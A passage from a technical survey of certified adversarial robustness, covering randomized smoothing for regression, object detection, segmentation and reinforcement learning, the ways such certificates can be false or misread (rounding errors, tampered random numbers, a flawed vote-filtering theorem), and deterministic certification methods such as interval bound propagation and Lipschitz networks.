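The obvious substitute for a vote is the average output over the noisy copies. Suppose a model predicts where the left edge of an object lies in an image 640 pixels wide, and returns 320 on every noisy copy. With σ = 0.25 and changes to the image of up to 0.36 in ℓ2 norm, the certificate for the average guarantees only that the prediction stays between 48 and 592. The range is this wide because the certificate uses only the average, which would also be 320 for a model that returned 0 half the time and 640 the other half. If the outputs are unbounded, there is no guarantee, because a rare but enormous output can move the average by any amount.

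Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, return the median instead. Their proof uses a threshold to turn the number back into a label. For any number y, call an output "low" if it is at most y. If a share q of the outputs is low at x, the Gaussian certificate guarantees a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) after any change of length up to ε. Now choose y so that q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). After the change, at least a share p of the outputs is still low, so percentile p can't have risen above y. The same argument works from below. Percentile p of the outputs at the changed input therefore lies between percentiles

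Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

of the outputs at x.

With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the median stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If every output is 320, both percentiles are 320 and the prediction can't move. If the outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, it can move by at most 7.2 pixels. Allowing for sampling error requires slightly more extreme values. Out of 2,000 sorted outputs, roughly the 100th and the 1,900th give limits that each hold with 99.999% confidence.

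### Trimmed averages

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a compromise between the average and the median. The method sorts the noisy outputs, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. It replaces plain averaging, which *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, 2025) certified only for models with bounded outputs.

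The user decides which outputs are acceptable, for example any position within 5 metres of a point. Unacceptable values lie at the two ends of the sorted list, so trimming removes them all if there are at most tn of them. Suppose each output is acceptable with probability 0.9 and n = 50. Without trimming, all 50 have to be acceptable, which happens 0.5% of the time. With t = 0.2, up to ten may be unacceptable, and the trimmed average is acceptable 99% of the time.

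The certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p_A is the share of acceptable outputs on the clean input and q is the share that the trimmed average needs. If p_A is 0.99 and the user wants an acceptable answer 99% of the time, a single noisy run has a radius of zero. With the trimming above, q is 0.9 and the radius is 1.04σ.

This guarantee is weaker than a median certificate, because the answer can be unacceptable some of the time even when the certificate is true. Rekavandi and colleagues also set lenient requirements in their tests, which predicted a camera's position from its photographs. They asked for an acceptable answer 80% or 90% of the time and estimated p_A with only 75% confidence, so each estimate had up to a one in four chance of being too high.

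Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* handles models whose outputs form several groups. If a model predicts that a car will turn left in half of its runs and right in the other half, the average is straight ahead, which it never predicted. The method therefore divides the possible outputs into clusters before trimming and averaging. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses the variance and gradient of the smoothed output to improve certificates. It also points out that the α-smoothing code measures how far the output moves from the base model's clean prediction rather than the smoothed model's, so published radii for the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

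### Boxes around objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a label. Median smoothing needs to know which box in one noisy copy corresponds to which box in another, but the number and order of the boxes vary. One extra box at the top of the list would shift all the others. Chiang and colleagues therefore put the boxes into separate bins, by label and by position on a three-by-three grid, and sort each bin by location. They then compute a median and two limits for every coordinate. A box counts as certified if its label can't change and even the worst box within the limits has an overlap of at least 50% with the true one. (Overlap here means the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.)

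The smoothed detector was YOLOv3, an existing model, with a denoiser in front of it and no retraining. On 5,000 photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, smoothing lowered its average precision without an attack from 48.7% to about 32%. Average precision is a standard score that rewards both finding objects and avoiding false detections. The certified score for changes of up to 0.36 was 4.2%. When YOLOv3 was smoothed without the denoiser, its score was 9.5% without an attack, and its certified score was 0.4%.

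A smaller test on 500 photographs, which kept only the most confident detections, shows how precision and recall contribute to the lost score. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found.

| Largest ℓ2 change | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (not certified) | 89.3% | 16.1% |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
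| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls much faster because the calculation counts every false box an adversary could create, and the number of these boxes grows quickly.

The true robustness is probably much better than the certified bound. An attack within the 0.36 limit lowered recall by only 1.1%, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that their bound was quite loose. One likely cause is that they bound each coordinate separately and then assume a single change can push all of them to their worst values at once. But the attack estimated its gradients from only five noisy copies, so its weakness may explain some of the gap.

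### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds the whole output at once. It works for any kind of output with a suitable measure of distance, including boxes, images and sets. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

Let R be the radius of a ball around this centre that still contains more than half of the outputs after any change to the input of length up to ε. Then the smoothed output can't move further than 2R. After a change, the new smallest ball contains at least half of the outputs and the old ball contains more than half, so they share a point. The new ball's radius is at most R, because the old ball also contains at least half of the outputs and the new ball is the smallest that does. Both centres are therefore within R of the shared point, so they are at most 2R apart.

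The Gaussian certificate requires R to be large enough that the ball contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x, which is 84% when ε = σ. Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein instead choose the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This loosens the guaranteed bound from 2R to 3R.

On a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80% between the boxes before and after the attack, for changes of up to 0.5 with ε = 2σ. This looks far better than the result for YOLOv3, but the task was much easier because the detector only had to find a face. The guaranteed overlap is also with the detector's original box, which may be wrong.

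### Two million pixels at once

A segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Center smoothing can guarantee that most of the labels stay the same, but not which ones. Identifying them requires certifying each pixel individually, and an image from the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes has 2,097,152 pixels. If each certificate has a failure probability of 0.001, about 2,100 could be false. In addition, a single unstable pixel reduces the radius for the whole image to zero.

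Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solve the second problem by abstaining on unstable pixels. They choose one threshold τ for the whole image and keep a pixel's label only if its top-class probability is above τ. The remaining pixels all have the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

Standard corrections for multiple testing address the first problem. For each pixel, the method computes the probability of getting at least as many votes for the label if the label's true share were only τ. The Bonferroni correction accepts the label if this probability is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. By the union bound, the chance that any accepted label is wrong is at most α. The number of votes required grows slowly with N. With τ = 0.75, α = 0.001 and 100 noisy copies, a label needs 89 votes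 if there is one pixel and 98 if there are two million.

Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee with fewer abstentions. It starts with the most certain pixel and relaxes the limit from α/N to α/(N − 1), α/(N − 2) and so on, until a pixel fails. In this example, once 90% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough.

The table gives results for 100 images from each of two datasets. The model labelled images at half their original width and height in the first four rows, and at a quarter in the last two.

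| Model | Radius | Cityscapes accuracy | Abstained | Pascal Context accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 96% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Trained with noise | – | 89% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Certified, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 48% | 9% |
| Certified, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Certified, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 29% | 30% |
| Certified, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 10% | 61% |

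Abstaining hardly lowers accuracy at the smallest radius, because the model mostly abstains where it would have been wrong or where the pixel's class doesn't count towards accuracy. Most of the drop in accuracy on Pascal Context comes from training with noise. Shrinking the image raises certified accuracy a lot at high noise levels because it averages neighbouring pixels. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, certified accuracy on Cityscapes was 34% at full size and 82% at a quarter of full size.

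These radii are small for such large images. A change of 0.17 can alter only about 1,850 of the 6.3 million colour values in a Cityscapes image by one level each. Certifying each Cityscapes image took 70 seconds or more, even with only 100 noisy copies.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by giving uncertain pixels a coarser label, such as "vehicle" instead of "car".

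Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply the same scheme to explanations of a classifier's decisions. Attribution methods score each pixel by its importance to the decision, but a tiny change to the image can alter the scores completely without changing the predicted class. Anani and colleagues label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", which turns the explanation into a two-class segmentation, so they can certify each pixel's label or abstain. Among 12 attribution methods tested on five ImageNet classifiers, LRP, which traces the output back through the layers, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, gave the best balance between robustness and usefulness. A pixel certified as important is one that the method reliably marks as important, but the classifier may not have relied on it.

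### When the adversary can react

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and collects rewards. An adversary can alter the observations, such as the frames of a video game, to reduce the total reward. One defence is to certify at every step that altering the observations would not change the agent's action. But if the certificate fails at one step, the guarantee for the whole game is lost, even if the action at that step hardly matters. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movement makes little difference while the ball is far away.

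One could instead treat all the observations in a game as a single long input and certify the total reward. The Gaussian proof doesn't cover this directly, because it assumes the adversary's change is fixed before the noise is drawn. In a game, the agent's moves reveal something about the noise in earlier observations, and the adversary can use this to choose the next change. For example, it might attack the second observation only if the noise in the first was unusually high. The attacked observations then no longer follow a Gaussian distribution around a fixed point.

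Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same bound holds anyway. Their agent adds new Gaussian noise to every observation. The adversary has a budget B for the whole game, measured as the ℓ2 length of all the changes together, and can divide it between the steps in any way. The proof simplifies the adversary one step at a time:

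1. For every adversary who makes random choices, there is one who follows a fixed rule and does at least as much damage.
2. The adversary may as well spend the whole budget, since a longer last change never helps the agent in the worst case.
3. Take the last two changes, with lengths a and b. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on their combined length, √(a² + b²). A single change of that length at the earlier of the two steps is equally harmful.
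4. Repeating step 3 leaves one change of length B to the first observation. At that point there is no earlier noise to react to, and the ordinary Neyman–Pearson argument applies.

If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability p when there is no attack, it therefore still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For example, an agent that wins 95% of its games wins at least 74% if B = σ and at least 36% if B = 2σ. Its individual actions may still change. To bound an average score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of every possible score and combine the results. The bound is tight because it is exact for a game whose outcome depends only on one number in the first observation.

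Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on two control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and two Atari games, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps. Each certificate used 10,000 games. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent got under attack. Smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, though the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak.

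The certificates did not scale to full-length games of Pong, probably because the worst case they cover is a game decided by the first observation. A real adversary would have to spread the budget over many points, which the certificates don't account for.

### CROP's certificates for actions and rewards

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can change every observation by up to ε. It studies agents that estimate each action's future reward, called its Q-value, and choose the action with the highest. CROP averages the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and puts the top two into the usual radius formula. The agent's action can't change within that radius. The radius is small if the top two Q-values are close together relative to the range of possible values. If that range is 0 to 10, averages of 5.5 and 5 give a radius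 of only 0.06σ.

For the total reward over H steps, CROP offers three bounds:

- **Average reward.** The changes have a combined length of at most ε√H, and a Lipschitz constant limits how far the average can fall. This bound is loose, partly because the constant is twice as large as necessary.
- **Median reward.** By median smoothing, the median under attack is at least percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) of the rewards without an attack. For 100 steps and ε = 0.1σ, that is the 16th percentile.
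- **Lowest possible reward.** At each step, the radii show which actions an adversary could force. CROP searches the tree of all games that could result and takes the lowest reward. This works only if the game itself has no randomness, and the tree can become very large.

The proofs of the first two bounds assume that the adversary's changes are a fixed sequence, so they don't cover an adversary who reacts to the noise. For the median, Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers this case and gives the same formula with B = ε√H. The tree search also covers it, because it follows every action that the adversary could force at each step.

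Wu and colleagues tested agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving simulation, and the results depended heavily on the game. Agents in Freeway tolerated noise levels of up to 1.0, and for some of them the lowest reward certified by the tree search equalled the reward under a real attack over a wide range of ε. In Pong, suitable noise levels were between 0.01 and 0.03, and the tree search certified a non-zero reward only for small changes. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly during play, so an adversary who can choose when to attack would do best to attack when the radius is small.

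## What a certificate guarantees, and how it has misled

The guarantee of Gaussian smoothing applies to a base classifier f, a noise level σ and an input x that are fixed before the noise is drawn. With probability at least 1 − α over the draws, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius R such that the ideal smoothed classifier g returns that class at every point less than R away from x. The ideal classifier uses the exact class probabilities under noise rather than a sample of votes.

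People have often taken this statement to mean more than it does. Some certificates have also been false, or could be, because of rounding errors, tampered random numbers or a mistake in a proof.

### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α limits the chance that one run on one input produces a false certificate. This limit applies to each input separately, whereas the guarantee of a proxy certificate holds only on average over inputs. But α doesn't limit the share of false certificates among those that CERTIFY issues. If f splits its votes evenly between two classes at x, for example, then at α = 0.001 CERTIFY abstains at least 999 times in 1,000, but nearly any certificate it does issue for x is false.

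On a test set of 10,000 inputs, α = 0.001 allows about ten false certificates on average. If CERTIFY abstains on 8,000 inputs, those ten would be among the remaining 2,000. The real number is probably lower, because an unlucky sample usually overstates p_A only slightly, and the radius is then false only if f is close to the worst case. A user who wants to be 99.9% sure that all 10,000 certificates are true can set α to 10⁻⁷ for each input. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

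Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image saves time. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that each certificate still has a failure probability of at most α, but the failures are no longer independent. One unlucky draw could produce many false certificates at once.

The guarantee also assumes that the input doesn't depend on the noise. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an input on which that sample is misleading. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore specify that the defender draws new noise for every query and that the adversary can't see it beforehand. Even then, each submission is another chance of a false certificate. An attacker who submits an evenly split input 1,000 times at α = 0.001 has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

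### The ideal classifier and the sampled answer

A user receives an estimate of g's answer, computed from a random sample. Even inside the certified radius, PREDICT may abstain, and it may return the wrong class with probability up to α. Someone who certifies x and later asks for a prediction at a nearby point relies on two samples, so the total chance of a wrong answer is up to 2α.

Anyone who claims to have broken a certificate must also distinguish the smoothed classifier's true answer from the majority vote in a sample. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce an attack on smoothed classifiers that they attribute to *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022). They suspected that the attack had treated the sample majority as the classifier's answer. If the top class has 55% of the vote at some point, a majority of 100 samples will go against it about 13% of the time.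 An attacker who tries 20 such points will probably get at least one false adversarial example. Proving that a certificate is false requires confidence bounds on the vote at both the original input and the perturbed one.

### Stability is not correctness

A classifier that labels every image "cat" gets the largest possible radius on every input, and all of its certificates are true. Measuring its certified accuracy would reveal the problem, but that requires the correct labels. Someone who uses the classifier on a new photograph sees only a label and a radius, and can't tell from these whether the label is correct.

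Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed how an attacker can exploit this. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change to the image that makes the base classifier give nearly all noisy copies the same wrong label. It does not limit the ℓ2 length of the change. Instead, it minimizes the classifier's average loss for the wrong label over 400 noisy copies, plus three penalties that keep the change inconspicuous:

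- a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels of the change, which keeps it smooth
- a penalty on the average change in each colour channel
- a penalty on changing red, green and blue by different amounts, which makes areas lighter or darker without altering their colour

The attack succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier had not abstained. In one case, a photograph of a black swan became a "hook". The average certified radii were:

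| Dataset | σ | Original images | Altered images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii than the originals at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe them as larger on average. They tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, so trying more might produce larger radii.

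These certificates are technically correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If an altered image has a certified radius of 0.65, the classifier gives every image within that distance the same wrong label. It labels the original image correctly, so the original must be further away, and the attack must have changed the image by more than the radius. The attack still shows that a large radius is poor evidence of a correct label when the attacker can make a large ℓ2 change.

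### Changes outside the threat model

Many changes that look harmless are very large in ℓ2 distance. Brightening every colour value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 0.05 produces an image at distance 19.4 from the original. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel produces about the same distance if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05. Even the best ImageNet methods certify under a third of images at radius 3.0.

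A classifier may well handle such changes correctly, but the ℓ2 certificate doesn't guarantee that it will. Other certificates cover rotations or patches, but each covers only the kind of change it was made for. A certificate against rotations of up to 30 degrees, for example, doesn't cover a rotated photograph with a sticker on it.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real numbers. Computers usually store a number with 24 significant binary digits and round the result of every addition, which can make a computed radius too large. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a neural network that a deterministic verifier had certified. Their attack succeeded against more than 50% of random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time against the network. For these rates, they measured the size of each adversarial change with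 ordinary computer arithmetic, which also rounds. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size instead, the rates were lower but above zero.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably solve this, because the error can grow with the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

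Voráček and Hein found a different fault in smoothing, with counterexamples far inside the radius. Adding noise to a pixel value a and rounding the result can produce some numbers but not others. The last digits of a noisy value therefore contain traces of the value before the noise. Their base classifier takes a single number z and returns class 1 if

(z − a) + a = z

in computer arithmetic, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, it held for all of the noisy copies of a but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, yet the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is only 0.82 away.

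The Gaussian proof relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping heavily. Rounding removes some of that overlap in each coordinate, and these losses compound. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found another image, at most two levels away in every colour value, that had at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of being able to produce the same noisy copy.

They used this to build a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes. Each of those images has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier on a known test set and an ordinary network on all other inputs, much as some carmakers made their engines run cleaner during emissions tests.

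The fix is to round each noisy value to a fixed grid before the base classifier receives it. The rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the usual certificate still applies. The software that generates the noise also introduces rounding errors, so adding noise and rounding afterwards isn't enough. Voráček and Hein instead compute the exact probability of every grid value in advance and use 64-bit random integers to choose among them. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that any value is wrong is below 4 in a million.

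With the repair, the example above gets a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when all images shared the same noise, and 31.7 seconds when each image got new noise. On the ordinary networks tested, certified accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Rounding has therefore probably not distorted published results much, but the repair is fast enough that there is little reason to omit it.

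### Tampered random numbers

The repair still depends on a fair source of random bits. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, asked what an attacker could do by controlling that source. If the noise is narrower than the defender believes, the base classifier has an easier task, so the vote can be too lopsided and the computed radius too large. For a linear classifier, secretly halving the noise's standard deviation doubles the computed radius.

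Replacing Gaussian noise with another distribution is fairly easy to detect, so Dahiya and colleagues made a smaller change inside PCG64, the default random-number generator of the widely used NumPy library. PCG64 produces 64-bit integers, which other software turns into Gaussian noise. That software uses eight bits to select a slice of the bell curve, another bit for the sign, and most of the rest for the position within the slice, so changing a single bit can distort the curve. By altering one bit in every 64, they made the procedure overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

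The attacker needs access to the defender's software, which is hard to get, but there is a precedent. Dahiya and colleagues cite a backdoored random number generator that the US National Security Agency promoted and that became the default in a commercial cryptography library. An auditor could probably expose this kind of tampering by repeating the certification with an independent generator.

### Votes that a filter discards

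A certificate can also be false because its proof is wrong. Lai and colleagues also applied AuditVotes, their method of discarding low-confidence votes on noisy graphs, to images. They stated as a theorem that the usual radius formula still holds for any filter if p_A and p_B are shares of the remaining votes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, they kept only votes with confidence above 0.9. They reported a certified accuracy of 67.1% at radius 0.5, compared with 41.0% for ordinary Gaussian smoothing and 55.4% for a diffusion denoiser.

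*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) showed that the theorem is false. Let s_A be the probability that the filter keeps a noisy copy and f labels it A, and let ζ be the probability that the filter keeps a copy at all. A's share of the remaining votes is then s_A/ζ. The Gaussian proof limits how fast s_A can change as the input moves, because s_A is the probability of a fixed set of points. It does not limit the ratio in the same way, because ζ changes too. Lai and colleagues applied the proof to s_A but then put the ratio into the formula. If a filter discards 90% of the copies and f labels 90% of the rest A, s_A is 0.09 but the ratio is 0.9.

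A one-dimensional example refutes the theorem. In it, σ = 1 and the filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which f labels A, and above 1, which f labels B. At the input −0.1, A has 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, B wins once the input passes 0, which is only 0.1 away. The error is much larger if the filter keeps only values below −5 or above 5. At −0.2, A then has 89% of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 1.2, although the boundary is 0.2 away.

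Discarding votes is safe if they still count in the total, as votes for an extra class that can never win. The radius is then

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)),

which gives exactly 0.1 in the first example. Dividing both probabilities by ζ doesn't affect which class wins, so this certifies the same classifier without running the network again.

Khilji and colleagues recertified the released CIFAR-10 model in this way on all 10,000 test images, and on the 2,021 images of a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. The certified accuracies at radius 0.5 were:

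| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining votes (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Discarded votes counted in the total | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

The filter had therefore made the valid certificates worse. On CIFAR-10 it discarded about half of the noisy copies, including many that the model had classified correctly. Khilji and colleagues also compared nine confidence thresholds on this model and found that not filtering was best.

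They then looked for actual label changes inside the claimed radii. They selected 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the model's outputs and ran a gradient attack on the 107 that had a positive claimed radius. They checked each apparent label change with 250,000 new noisy copies of the original image and as many of the altered one, and confirmed 12 changes. In one, the label changed from "horse" to "deer" after a change of length 0.467, although the claimed radius was at least 0.474. The 12 cases prove that some certificates were false, but they don't show how common false certificates are, because the attack may have missed some and the audit covered only one trained model at one noise level.

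Khilji and colleagues did not audit the certificate for graphs, but its published theorem has the same flaw: it puts shares of the remaining votes into a calculation that requires shares of all votes. The flaw matters little for the Citeseer citation network, because cleaning up the noisy graphs without any filter had already raised certified accuracy against 20 added links to 70.9%, and the filter raised it only to 72.6%.

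### The charge of "security theater"

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism in *Position*, where they argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that attacked inputs can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with an input. In their example, a constant classifier gives the same class 75% of the vote everywhere, so every input has a certified radius of 0.67σ.

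The strongest reply is that certificates were never meant to detect attacks. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard use, in which the defender certifies whatever input arrives, altered or not. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 and the received image has a certified radius above 0.5. The unknown original is then inside the certified ball, so it has the same label. Any attack therefore left the label unchanged, and the user doesn't need to know whether one occurred.

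This also limits how many errors an attacker can cause. If the user accepts only labels certified at radius 0.5, then apart from sampling failures, the smoothed classifier would have given the original image the same label as any wrong one the user accepts. One of the ImageNet classifiers tested by Sun, Mao and Vechev was right on 74.4% of images without an attack. An attacker limited to radius 0.5 could therefore get a wrong label accepted on at most about 25.6% of images, but could make the user reject many more.

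For some threat models, the direction of the change matters. If attackers add words to a text, the certificate for the received text has to cover deletions, because deleting those words restores the original.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change if the attacker stays within the certified radius. They object that nobody can force a real attacker to do so, since the attacker may rotate the image or use a different norm. The objection is fair, and it applies to any guarantee with a stated threat model. The certificate still rules out every attack within that model, which no empirical defence can do.

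They also argue that publishing certificates helps attackers, who learn where adversarial examples can't be and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Publishing a certificate may save an attacker some work, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because there are still no adversarial examples inside the radius. An attacker who has the base classifier can compute the certificate anyway, so the advice matters mainly for online services, where users normally see only the predicted label.

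Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures. This is their answer to the argument that partial protection is better than none. They did not measure how users interpret certificates, so the size of this risk is unknown. Stating the norm, the radius and α next to each certificate would at least make it harder to mistake the certificate for general protection.

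## Deterministic certification compared, 2018 to 2026

Deterministic methods certify a classifier by analysing the network itself, so they need no noisy copies of the input and have no failure probability. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three deterministic methods for ℓ2 changes, of which Wong and colleagues' was the strongest. They compared the largest network that Wong and colleagues had released, a small residual network, with a smoothed classifier whose base classifier had the same design. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and with a 110-layer base classifier it certified more at every radius.

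Cohen and colleagues attributed the first result to Wong and colleagues' training having driven many weights to zero, whereas a base classifier for smoothing can use all of its weights. Deterministic methods therefore needed networks that were easy to analyse but could still learn a hard task. Researchers have since tried training networks so that bounds on their outputs stay tight, and building them from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input.

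### Passing bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. If a layer computes Wz + b and its inputs lie within r of a centre μ, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP applies a ReLU to both ends of each interval. It certifies an image if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. Calculating these bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

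Intervals don't record how the values depend on one another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results. The output is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but IBP gives −4 to 4. Such errors grow with every layer.

Linear relaxation bounds each value by linear functions of the input, so it gets this example right. It loses precision only at ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative. Branch-and-bound recovers that precision by splitting each of these ReLUs into its two cases, as exact verifiers do, and bounding each case separately. It continues until it has proved every case safe, found a counterexample or run out of time.

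### Certified training for ℓ∞ changes

Even the best verifiers fail on most networks that are accurate. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried to verify an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 88.7% accuracy. They allowed 1,000 seconds per image and could not certify any of the first ten images.

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. With IBP, this means computing the loss from the correct class's lowest possible score and the other classes' highest. Tighter relaxations give worse networks than loose intervals do, probably because they make the loss discontinuous and hard to minimize. But training on IBP alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so newer methods use a mixture such as

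(1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_IBP.

L_attack, the loss at an adversarial example, is at most the true worst-case loss, and L_IBP is at least that loss. As w falls, ordinary accuracy rises, while certified accuracy rises at first and then collapses. Melis and colleagues tested values of w between 0.0005 and 0.05 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The final certification usually uses branch-and-bound, because the bounds from IBP are too loose for networks trained this way.

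The two newest methods also use an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), trains a network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, even on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of 2/255, plain IBP training certifies 56.0% of images and has an ordinary accuracy of 67.5%. CC-Dist certifies 64.4% with an accuracy of 81.6%, and AD-CERT 65.1% with 79.2%. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, it scored 5.4 points below AD-CERT. The real gap is probably under a point, since De Palma got much better results with CC-Dist's original settings.

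In 2018, Wong and colleagues' chain of networks had already scored 63.6% at a radius of 2/255, but that score doesn't guarantee that the chain's label stays the same within that radius. When the first network certifies an image, a change that small can't alter that network's label, but it can stop the network from certifying the changed image. The image then passes to the next network, which may give a different label.

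At 8/255, certified training of ReLU networks has hardly progressed. Plain IBP certifies 35.3% and AD-CERT 35.8%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. SortNet has the best result in Melis and colleagues' comparison, 40.4%. Its units compute ℓ∞ distances. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the input to a fixed point can't change by more than the input does, so the network has a small Lipschitz constant by design.

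### The Lipschitz certificate

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of such networks. Let F(x) be the list of scores that a network gives its classes, and suppose that F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm:

‖F(x + v) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖v‖₂.

The lead of class y over class j is F_y − F_j. This is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. The length of that vector is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in F, which is at most √2 · L‖v‖₂. If the top class leads the runner-up by m, the label therefore stays the same as long as

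‖v‖₂ < m/(√2 · L).

With L = 1 and m = 0.7, the radius is 0.49. The older formula, m/(2L), would give 0.35. It requires only that each score change by at most L per unit of distance, so the top score could fall at that rate while the runner-up rises at the same rate. Here L limits all the scores together, so the two can't both change at the full rate. If F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, as in SortNet, the radius is again m/(2L).

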